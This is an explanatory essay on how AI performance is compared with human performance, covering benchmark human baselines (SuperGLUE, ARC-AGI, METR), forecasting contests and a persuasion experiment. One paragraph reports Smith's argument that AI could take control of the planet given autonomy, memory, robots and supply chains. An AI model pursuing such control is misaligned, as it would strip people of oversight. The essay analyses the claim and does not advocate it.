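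### How long the crossings took

| Task | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner, 1957 | above the best human rating, 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | beginner, about 1956 | close to the best player, 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | above beginners, by 1987 | above the best player, 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | beginner | high professional | about 20 |
| ImageNet | untrained person | trained person | 3 |

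The last two rows come from one-line summaries by AI Impacts. StarCraft is a video game, and ImageNet is a collection of photographs that programs sort into categories.

In the board games, machines took decades to go from beating beginners to beating champions. That counts against the idea that a machine that reaches ordinary human ability will pass Einstein almost at once. However, board games are a poor sample of human abilities because they have fixed rules and clear winners. AI Impacts warns that most of its examples are board games and that things may be different elsewhere. A study of arithmetic, for example, would presumably have found that machines went from worse than beginners to better than the best humans almost immediately.

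The dates are also uncertain. The starting point for chess comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts couldn't find, and the history of draughts from Wikipedia articles that contradicted one another. The rows also end at different levels of human skill, because a trained person on ImageNet isn't the equivalent of a world champion. The shorter times lower in the table are therefore not good evidence of a trend, and they are even weaker grounds for predicting how long a machine will take to pass people at running a hospital.

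The best human performance can also improve. AI Impacts suspects that the best human chess rating is higher than it would have been without chess programs, because top players learn from them. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (Bilalic and Vaci, 2024), which analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite players, also argues that AI has improved human play. Chess programs are still stronger than the best human players.

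### Whether partial superiority counts

AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* points out that if superintelligence means exceeding human intelligence, a basic calculator qualifies. By a similar argument, dogs are superintelligent at catching drug smugglers. These examples are a problem only for definitions that don't mention breadth. AI Myths also quotes one of Bostrom's definitions, which requires superiority across "many very general cognitive domains". Calculators and chess programs don't meet it because they outperform humans only in narrow domains.

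Smith's argument is more interesting because it concerns a combination of abilities. He thinks that language models read, reason and recognise patterns about as well as a person, and also have the memory and speed that computers have long had. A calculator's speed is useful only for arithmetic, but a system that can read can apply its speed to law, medicine or history. It can go through a scientific literature in minutes and work in many specialisms at once, which no person can do. Smith concludes that superintelligence already exists. He accepts that AI's abilities are uneven, but says that people's are too, and gives the example that his rabbit hears better than he does.

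One difficulty with these comparisons is that people have computers too. In 2021, a scientist with a laptop could already combine human reasoning with machine memory and speed. With language models, the information no longer has to pass through a person. Suppose a field has 10,000 papers of 5,000 words each. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work, to read them all, and a laptop would not speed up their reading. Language models therefore have an advantage over the scientist, though a smaller one over a large team that can divide up the papers.

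Smith's own account raises another difficulty, because he says that AI may never be much better than the most thoughtful people at taste, judgment and intuition. If these are among the domains of interest, an AI with that limit doesn't meet Bostrom's 2014 definition, which requires greatly exceeding people in "virtually all" of them. It also doesn't meet the description in Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, of a system that exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains. "Many very general cognitive domains" is a weaker requirement, and Smith has a reasonable case under that wording, at least where speed and breadth matter most.

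Smith also offers a different test: whether AI could take control of the planet. People did this despite being worse than animals at some tasks, so AI wouldn't need to be better than people at everything either. That seems right, but it is a claim about power. Smith thinks AI could take control if it had permanent autonomy, long-term memory, capable robots and an automated supply chain. Robots and supply chains aren't cognitive abilities, but long-term memory is. The superhuman memory in Smith's argument is really storage, though, because a system can have access to an enormous drive and still be unable to learn from what happened to it last week.

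### Intelligence or equipment

Other critics accept that machines will outperform people but attribute this to better equipment rather than greater intelligence. In their view, a system with more memory, faster processing and many copies of itself still performs the same mental operations as a person. They would call it superintelligent only if it could do something that people couldn't do even with unlimited time.

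This distinction matters for the claim that machines will have thoughts no person could ever follow. It matters less for definitions based on performance, because people don't have unlimited time, and Bostrom counts a mind that is merely much faster as one form of superintelligence. The computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem in the 1970s, which Smith mentions, checked a very large number of cases. A person could follow any one of them, but the mathematicians needed a computer to get through them all. Few people would deny that humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees, even though one could also describe a human as a chimpanzee with better equipment.

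It is also not always clear what counts as equipment. Smith cites an experiment in which GPT-5 ran an automated laboratory and reduced the cost of producing a protein by 40%. A commentator he quotes says the system tested 6,000 combinations per round, while a researcher might manage 20 or 30 in a good month. Much of that lead must come from the laboratory's robots, which a human chemist could have used too. Measuring the model's contribution would require giving the same laboratory to a chemist, or to a simple program that chose combinations at random.

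The same kind of comparison helps with memory and speed. Psychologists treat both as parts of intelligence when they test people, because a person can't buy more of either. A computer's owner can, which makes them look like resources. If adding memory or time improves a system's results without any change in its method, we can reasonably credit the resource. In the chess benchmark, hardware accounted for at most half of the improvement, so at least half had other causes. Merkle similarly thought in 1988 that a machine with human skills might need little more hardware than already existed, if someone knew how to organise it.

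The split makes no difference to Bostrom's definition, because an intellect qualifies if it performs well enough, whatever the reason. It matters much more to Chollet's, which depends on how efficiently a system learns.

### Withdrawing the word

Smith observes that a hundred years ago most people would probably have counted fast calculation and memorisation as part of intelligence. Once computers could do both, people began to reserve the word for what machines still couldn't do. AI Myths calls this the "AI effect" and quotes a remark attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet".

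Many people expected a machine that could beat a chess champion to be clever in other ways, because people who are brilliant at chess usually have other abilities too. Deep Blue beat the champion but was useless at everything else, so it was sensible to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence. But it would be unreasonable to stop counting an ability just because a machine has acquired it. If people did this every time, no machine could ever be superintelligent, because the only abilities that still counted would be the ones it lacked.

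Smith notes that most benchmarks for AGI, such as ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam, concentrate on things that computers couldn't do in 2021. Such tests help show whether the remaining human advantages are disappearing, but they give little weight to a machine's ability to remember a library or work through a million cases overnight. A machine that only equalled people on these tests could therefore be well ahead of them in work that also requires memory and speed.

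## Controlled tests of people against AI systems

The claim that a machine equals or beats people on a benchmark depends on two scores, and testers often take much less care over the human one. This score, called the human baseline, comes from giving the same test to a sample of people. Testers have to recruit these people, decide whether to train them, set their pay and time limit, choose which tools and how many attempts to allow, and combine their answers into one number.

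That last step can be enough to decide whether a machine is superhuman. Suppose five people answer a set of yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Their average score is 80%. If the testers take the majority answer to each question, the human score rises to 94%, and if they count a question as solved when at least one person got it right, it rises to 99.97%. A machine that scores 90% therefore beats the average person but loses to the majority vote. (Real people tend to make the same mistakes, so pooling their answers usually helps less than this.)

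### Language benchmarks

SuperGLUE, a set of ten tests of English comprehension, shows how inconsistent these choices can be. By 2023, the human baseline had fallen to eighth place in the overall ranking, and some researchers were calling the leading systems superhuman. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined where the human scores came from.

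One test on the leaderboard asks whether one sentence follows from another. The people who took it first practised on 20 examples, and only those who got at least 65% right could continue. Five people then answered each question, and their majority vote scored 93.6%. Another test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The human score on that test, 80%, was an average of individual scores. The leaderboard therefore compared AI systems with a trained and selected panel on one test and with typical individuals on another.

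Participants' pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. On the test with the lowest known rate, people scored 91.7% and the best of the five leading AI systems scored 96.4%. Declerck and colleagues suspect that the low pay contributed to this gap. That seems plausible, but the tests also differed in difficulty, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of pay.

The systems often had to answer many more questions than the people did. In the most extreme case, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages, people answered 100 questions and the systems answered 3,245. People got 89% right and the best system 92.4%. With only 100 questions, the standard error of the human score is

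$$\sqrt{\frac{0.89\times0.11}{100}}\approx0.031$$

or about 3 percentage points. The 95% range for the human score therefore runs from about 83% to 95%, so the system's lead could easily be due to which questions the testers happened to pick.

Some of the official answers were also wrong. One question asked what affects changes in an object's motion, and the answer key marked "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. Someone who understands the passage would treat the two answers the same and lose a mark on one, whereas a system trained on thousands of similar questions may learn the quirks of the people who wrote the key. In several sets of questions about whether a second sentence follows from a first, systems did surprisingly well without seeing the first.

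At a language-technology conference in Copenhagen, 25 attendees tried six questions asking whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On three of the six, most disagreed with the official answer key. For example, the key says "fall" has the same meaning in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces", but 17 of the 24 people who answered thought the meanings were different. Only about 52% of all answers matched the key. The organisers may well have picked doubtful cases, but a machine's matching the key on all six would be little evidence of a superhuman understanding of English.

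Declerck and colleagues found no real evidence either that language models were superhuman or that people were still better. That seems right for the specialised systems they studied, but it doesn't establish how people compare with later models.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) found similar problems on a larger scale in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. They drew up a checklist and applied it to 115 human baselines in studies of large AI models. They concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and machines. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capability, draws on their work to judge whether a paper's human comparison is adequate.

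Better reporting would at least let readers see which choices the testers made. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. It also asks developers to explain any difference in how the human and machine scores summarise the results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports against the whole standard and found that the reports gave many details inconsistently and omitted a few.

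Studies that use people as judges have similar gaps. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed papers in which people rate machine-written text and found that only 9% reported statistical metrics. None used a power analysis, which calculates how large a sample a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

### ARC-AGI and the human panel

The ARC-AGI tests, which Chollet began in 2019 alongside his definition of intelligence as efficient learning, are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no language or specialist knowledge, and each has its own rule, so memorising answers shouldn't help.

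The first version of ARC-AGI never had an official human baseline measured under consistent conditions. Two people who checked its private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. *H-ARC* (2024) gave each public puzzle to about ten people recruited online, with three attempts each, and found that 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88%, at an estimated cost of $20,000 per puzzle. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues wrote in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that this surpassed the "nominal human baseline", but it was well below both checkers' scores.

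For the second version, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in a conference room. They paid each person $115–150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every puzzle solved. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has given the average test-taker's score as 60%, but has also said that people can solve every puzzle. Chollet and colleagues report several other figures:

| What they counted | Human result |
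|---|---|
| Attempts at every grid they tried out, including puzzles they later dropped | 62% |
| Attempts at grids, as reported after they had selected the puzzles | 66% |
| Attempts, with the results grouped by puzzle | 75% |
| Selected puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% |

The human average also depends on what counts as an attempt. The researchers counted any look at a puzzle that lasted more than five seconds, so someone who glanced at one for ten seconds and moved on lowered the average.

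The 100% follows from the way they chose the puzzles, because a puzzle had to have at least two successful solvers to stay in the test. This is a sensible way to check that ordinary people can solve the puzzles, but it says little about how many a typical person can solve. Suppose ten people try a puzzle and each has a 30% chance of solving it. The chance that at least two succeed is

$$1-0.7^{10}-10\times0.3\times0.7^{9}\approx0.85$$

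so most puzzles this hard would pass, even though a typical person would fail seven out of ten of them. In fact, between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and they did much better than this. But "humans solve 100%" still describes a panel, while a machine's score describes one system. A fairer comparison with the panel would run the system as many times as there were people and count the puzzles that it solved at least twice.

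### How ARC-AGI-3 defines the human score

The third version replaces the puzzles with short games that have no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and a game stayed in the test only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter with it. Many games had six or more successful players. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore again describes the panel as a whole, and it would hold even for a game that eight of the ten people failed.

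The machine's score doesn't use that 100%. It depends on how many actions the machine takes compared with a human baseline, which the testers set separately for each level. They rank the people who finished the level by the number of actions they took, and use the middle person's number. If the number of finishers is even, they use the slower of the middle two. If $h$ is this number and $a$ is the number of actions the machine took, its score for a level is

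$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes five times as many scores 4%. The official test stops the machine after that. Later levels have more weight, and levels that the machine doesn't finish score zero.

The human standard varies between levels because each level's ranking excludes the people who failed it. If nine of the ten players finish, the baseline is the fifth-best result, but if only two finish, it is the second-best, which is much more demanding. A machine can also score below 100% without being worse than the average person. Someone who finished every level with 20% more actions than the baseline would score about 69%, and someone who got stuck halfway through the games would score much less.

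The testers also count only actions, so the machine can reason for any length of time between moves and take any number of internal steps that don't change the game. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expressed the hope that this measure would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn. It does allow a comparison of efficiency in actions, but the result would be different if the testers counted time or money.

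### Two scores on one day

At the test's release in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18% respectively, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same day in September, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the "Standard" harness carries forward only notes that the model has chosen to keep. The "Provider Adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when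 its reasoning setting was switched off. TNW also acknowledges that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without mentioning that Sol had used the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that Sol did much better when it could keep its reasoning.

Scores from the Standard harness are good for comparing models with each other, because the harness works the same way for every company's model. Scores from the adapter seem fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human players could remember what they had tried and why. A person who forgot their reasoning after each move and kept only a few notes would probably play badly too.

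*ARC-AGI-3* originally planned to use no harness for official scores, because a harness can contain its designers' solutions. In one game, the model Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a hand-built harness, but in another it scored 0% both ways. The concern about designers' solutions is a good reason to exclude harnesses that include strategies for these games, but a much weaker reason to exclude a general feature that preserves a model's own reasoning.

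ARC Prize reports that Astra, presumably with the adapter, used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. It is therefore superhuman at these games in the limited sense that it is more efficient than the typical person tested. This doesn't show that it is more efficient than the best player, and the score, which is capped at 100%, can't show how far ahead Astra is. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games. The designers intended people to be able to finish a game in about 20 minutes.

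A later paper, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), shows how much the result depends on which levels are counted. Its system finished 143 of 183 levels and matched or beat the human baseline on 66% of those, which the paper calls "super-human action efficiency on resolved environments". Counted over all 183 levels, the share is only about 52%. However, the human baseline also leaves out failures, so counting only finished levels treats the system and the people the same way. The system's overall score was 59.4%, and a second run with more features switched on scored 63.5%. Both runs used the public games, which are easier than the private ones, and *ARC-AGI-3* rejects scores on the public games as a measure of progress towards AGI.

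### Working time as a measure of difficulty

A percentage has a maximum, so once a machine reaches it the test can't register further improvement. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, avoids this by measuring the length of tasks in skilled human working time. It pays people with the relevant skills to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

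$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

where $b$ sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the system's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. If $h$ is two hours and $b$ is 1, the system succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks but only 20% of eight-hour ones.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not how long they take the system, which might finish a two-hour task in five minutes. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean the system can do half of everything a skilled person does in two hours, since the tasks are a small sample, mostly from one field. People's times also vary with how well they know the work. An engineer who wrote a program may fix it in an hour when an equally good newcomer needs a day, so the choice of engineer could change the horizon considerably.

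Unlike IQ scores, working times allow ratios, since eight hours is twice four hours. But measuring human times on long tasks is slow and expensive. In January 2026, METR's collection included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and only 5 had measured human times. The others relied on estimates, so the human measurements are weakest for long tasks, which matter most for judging the strongest systems. If those estimates were all double the true times, a horizon that depended mainly on them would be about double its correct length.

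### Plans for broader comparisons

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults on ten faculties. Testers would keep the questions private, so that a system can't have trained on the answers, and an independent party would check the results. People would get the same instructions, response format and tools as the system.

It is hard to give people and AI systems equal tools in a test. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures search instead of memory, even if people have the same access. Removing the search tool would fix this, but the result might then be a poor guide to how the system performs in use, and a company may not disclose which tools its system has built in. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system and decide which tools to allow for each test. They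 also say that good tests are scarce for several faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, so most of this programme is still a plan.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* proposes defining superintelligence by a statistical margin over groups of experts, which would also require human baselines. The experts and the AI system would work under the same limits on cost and equipment, and testers would publish the thresholds beforehand. Fixing the rules in advance is a strength because it prevents a developer from choosing a convenient margin after seeing the results.

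However, the margin does not reflect how much the result would change with a different group of experts, so a system could pass comfortably against a weak panel. The scale allows a family to contain as few as five tasks. With five tasks, the typical threshold of a two-standard-error lead corresponds to a confidence level of about 88%, assuming that the leads follow a bell curve, rather than the roughly 95% that the paper gives. The scale also lets testers replace the experts with the best existing automated systems, in which case passing might not show that a system had beaten people.

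### Performance and competence

Even a well-made baseline shows only how people and machines performed on a particular test. The psychologist Chaz Firestone, in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), distinguishes performance from competence, which is what a system knows or can do. For example, someone who can't read a sign from across the street still knows how to read. Firestone argues that a fair comparison should put similar limits on people and machines, or adapt the task to each, before anyone concludes that one has an ability the other lacks.

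In ARC-AGI-3, people see coloured pictures, while a model may receive a grid of numbers. The subtitle of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* claims that "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3", which would mean that some models fail because they can't make out the scene. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper disagrees, citing the game that Opus 4.6 played well once it had a hand-built harness. That result shows that the model could read that game's grids, but it doesn't rule out the problem in other games. It also shows that a model can score 0% despite considerable competence.

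High scores can mislead as well. During a test on an earlier version of ARC, Gemini 3 used the correct number-to-colour code for ARC puzzles, although its instructions mentioned neither the code nor ARC. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the model had met ARC puzzles in training. The model may still have reasoned well about the new puzzles, but its score can't be read the same way as the score of someone who had never seen such a puzzle.

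The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), thinks critics often hold machines to an idealised human standard. They treat a machine's odd mistake as proof that it doesn't understand, but excuse similar mistakes by people as lapses of attention. *ARC-AGI-3*, for example, says that AI reasoning depends on knowledge of a subject and human reasoning does not. Yet in a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, most people can't tell which cards they must turn over to check a rule about letters and numbers, but most succeed when a rule with the same logic is about who may drink alcohol.

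Declerck and colleagues similarly want systems to explain their answers before anyone calls them superhuman, because people can explain theirs. But they admit that even people find it hard to give an informative explanation for some of these questions. If explanations are part of the standard, testers should collect them from people too and mark both sets the same way.

Buckner's complaint also applies to some of the human baselines. When testers drop the people who failed a level, or count a puzzle as solved because two people out of ten solved it, the "human" they describe makes fewer mistakes than most people. That standard is reasonable for finding out whether a task is within human ability. But testers need to include the failures if they want to know whether a machine would do better than the people who now do a job.

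## Evidence on how far performance can rise above the best people

A machine can greatly exceed the best people at a task only if they fall well short of the best possible performance. In draughts, perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, and the best players have almost no room to improve. If most important work were like draughts, a machine could match the best people at everything without ever being far ahead. Bostrom's definition would still make sense, but nothing could meet it.

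The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to this position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think there are "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks" in which AI can "blow past human performance", as it does in chess. People lose at chess because they calculate slowly, but most work doesn't depend on fast calculation or quick reactions. They argue that many other areas have a high "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the events themselves, and that people are already close to that limit.

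Narayanan and Kapoor predict from this that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading others "to act against their own self-interest". Both predictions are narrower than a claim about forecasting or persuasion in general. They also admit it's unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience. That allowance could be large, since a machine's lead might come mostly from never getting tired.

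Their companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), applies the thesis to every kind of AI and accepts that parts of the framework may eventually need revising. A critic's reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), says the predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be.

Narayanan distinguishes three kinds of human limits in a set of slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*. Some are computational, as in chess, some are intrinsic to the task, as in writing, and some come from a lack of knowledge, as in medical research. The best known treatment for a disease may be very far from the best possible one, but faster thinking won't close the gap if the answer depends on trials nobody has run.

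### Why a forecast has a ceiling

Forecasters often measure their errors with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event's true probability is $p$ and a forecaster says $f$, the expected score is

$$p(1-f)^2+(1-p)f^2=p(1-p)+(f-p)^2$$

The forecaster can reduce only the last term. If $p$ is 0.7, the best possible expected score is 0.21, and a forecaster who says 0.6 can expect 0.22. Even a far more intelligent rival can beat this forecaster's expected score by at most 0.01 by estimating the same probability better.

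A forecaster can gain more from information that changes the probability. Suppose that half of the events that seem to have a probability of 0.7 really have a probability of 0.9, the other half have 0.5, and some neglected evidence shows which are which. A forecaster who uses the evidence has an expected squared error of 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25. This is 0.04 lower than forecasting 0.7 every time, a gain four times as large as that from correcting a forecast of 0.6 to 0.7.

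The error that Narayanan and Kapoor call irreducible is irreducible only for someone with a given amount of information. Whether people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy depends on how much useful evidence the best forecasters miss, which can't be calculated from the formula.

Kaj Sotala considered the question in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, first written in 2016. He accepts that prediction has limits. Small errors in a weather model grow as the forecast extends further ahead, and beyond some point extra computing power hardly helps. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. Fellow psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein attributed this to the task rather than the experts. They asked how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised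 eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and whether anyone could have known.

Sotala replies that a limit can be far above human performance. Weather forecasting was once mostly guesswork, but modern meteorology made much of the weather predictable. Tetlock's later work also found people who were much better than their peers at predicting events some months ahead. On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2, where random guessing gets 0.5, these "superforecasters" scored 0.25 in their first year and other participants scored 0.37. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07. The questions differed between the years, so the improvement may not all be skill, but the first year's best score was not a ceiling.

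According to Sotala, people can usually handle only about three causes and six steps when they imagine how a situation will develop, whereas computer models can include thousands of variables. An AI could also investigate several explanations at once and pool the results, without each part having to read the same material, as the members of a human team must. Most of these advantages come from memory and parallel work, but they could still improve forecasts, because a system that reads more may find evidence that changes its probability estimate.

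He also cites a long-term study of exceptionally able young people, which found that those with more ability achieved more even near the top of the human range. Among those in the top 1%, 3.8% of the lowest quarter had earned patents, compared with 7.5% of the highest quarter. In a group selected at one in 10,000, 19% had earned patents. This is some evidence against a ceiling on performance just above ordinary experts, at least for invention, but it can't show what would happen beyond the most able people.

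### How much room forecasters have left

Daniel Reeves thinks the best human forecasters may be near the limit. He cites a 2010 study he co-wrote, in which prediction markets, where people bet on future events, beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports results and 6% for cinema takings. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander objects that leagues deliberately make sport hard to predict, for example by capping salaries so that teams are evenly matched. Reeves and his colleagues had anticipated this and checked games between winning and losing teams, where the markets' advantage was still small. But skill seems to help more in geopolitics than in sport, since professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus improve on a guess of 50% by about 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for the markets in the sports study.

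Alexander uses three analogies to try to estimate how far AI could surpass the best people at forecasting, on a scale where the average person scores 0, professional forecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. AI would score 56 if its eventual lead over the best people were like the markets' lead over statistical models, 65 if it were like the lead of an elite team called Samotsvety over ordinary superforecasters, and 85 if it were like the lead of chess programs over grandmasters.

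He then imagines a market of strong human forecasters that puts an event at 50%. If the event is going to happen, these three systems would on average give it 54%, 56% and 62%. If a system's probabilities are well calibrated and half of such events happen, 54% corresponds to an expected Brier score of 0.23 and 62% to 0.19, compared with the market's 0.25. These gains would be useful to someone who bets or plans for a living, but the systems would still be far from certain about what will happen. Alexander calls some of the inputs guesses, and none of the analogies is certain to hold. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people and a 30% chance that it will level off near them.

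### AI in forecasting contests

Expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model in *ForecastBench* (2024), which set 1,000 questions about events that hadn't happened yet, so no system could have seen the answers in training. Superforecasters still led in March 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, thought the gap had probably closed (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

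Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections deserve attention. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment points out in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the superforecasters made their predictions two years earlier, on different questions. The comparison therefore depends on how well the testers can adjust for the difficulty of each set of questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that some of the questions can be answered with little more than a database. Climate records help a great deal in predicting whether July 2026 will be the warmest July ever, but no comparable records exist for predicting a coup.

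AI systems may also be copying people. For some questions they can see the current price on a prediction market, which already combines the views of many forecasters. *The copier line*, an analysis of 423,396 forecasts on such questions, reports a correlation of 0.994 between one model's forecasts and the prices it had seen. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. A system that copies a good price will look like a good forecaster but can never do much better than the market. If copying explains the tie, we learn little from it about how well a machine could forecast from its own evidence.

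The Metaculus Cup avoids the problem of old baselines because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. In the spring 2026 Cup, people came first and second, and a system from the company Preseen came third. Alexander calls this a statistical dead heat in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten).

A single win by either side in the Cup is weak evidence of greater skill, because luck matters a great deal with only about fifty questions. Suppose every event has a true probability of 0.7, and one forecaster always says 0.7 while another always says 0.6. No one could forecast better than the first, yet the first would lose to the second in about one contest in five. Reducing that to one in twenty would take more than 200 independent questions.

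Metaculus has also compared AI systems with professional forecasters in quarterly contests. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the professionals led in all four contests from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, though their lead in one could easily have been due to chance. These results are over a year old. Some studies have reported better results for AI by testing it on events whose outcomes were already known, but according to the same analysis, these studies are hard to trust because the answers can leak into the material that a system reads.

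None of these contests shows AI far above the best people. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this, but we would also expect it if AI were on its way to surpassing the best people. The contests also don't include teams with simple tools, which Narayanan and Kapoor specify in their prediction and which would be harder to beat.

An AI system that only matches people in accuracy can still produce far more forecasts, since it can forecast a thousand questions while a person studies one. Alexander met a founder who said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Even if that is true and not mostly luck, a trader can make money by reacting first or by watching thousands of markets at once, without judging any of them better than an expert. The forecasting contests provide more evidence about breadth than chess does, because their questions cover many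 subjects, but they test only one kind of output, a probability.

### Persuasion

The most thorough comparison of AI with skilled persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

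The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
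|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI, read its instructions and saw what it would have said in their own past conversations. Their slight improvement could have been due to chance. The AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 points to 4.1 when the researchers compared each group only with the AI in its own experiment. The best of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI, so the AI comes out ahead whichever of them is taken as the standard.

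The AI seems to have argued about as well as elite debaters, with its lead coming almost entirely from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' reply length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The slowed AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters only about 5, so the debaters may have persuaded more per claim.

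Some of the speed gap came from the rules, which didn't let people paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of good arguments could send 300 words in a few seconds, so the lead might be smaller in a test that allowed this. That test would measure people with better tools, which is the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor prefer.

Even so, the result fits poorly with their account. They treat speed as irrelevant to most work, but here it gave the AI its advantage in an ordinary argument about policy. The AI also shifted people's views about 40% further than the coached debaters did, so the debaters hadn't reached the limit of how persuasive a 14-minute conversation can be.

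The experiments don't refute the prediction, because agreeing with a policy isn't acting against one's own interests. The fourth experiment comes closer. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised about 21 pence more per person and the canvassers about 7 pence more. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already observed, when discussing an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus, that people often give to charity voluntarily. Donations of at most £1 are also weak evidence about whether an AI could persuade someone to hand over their savings.

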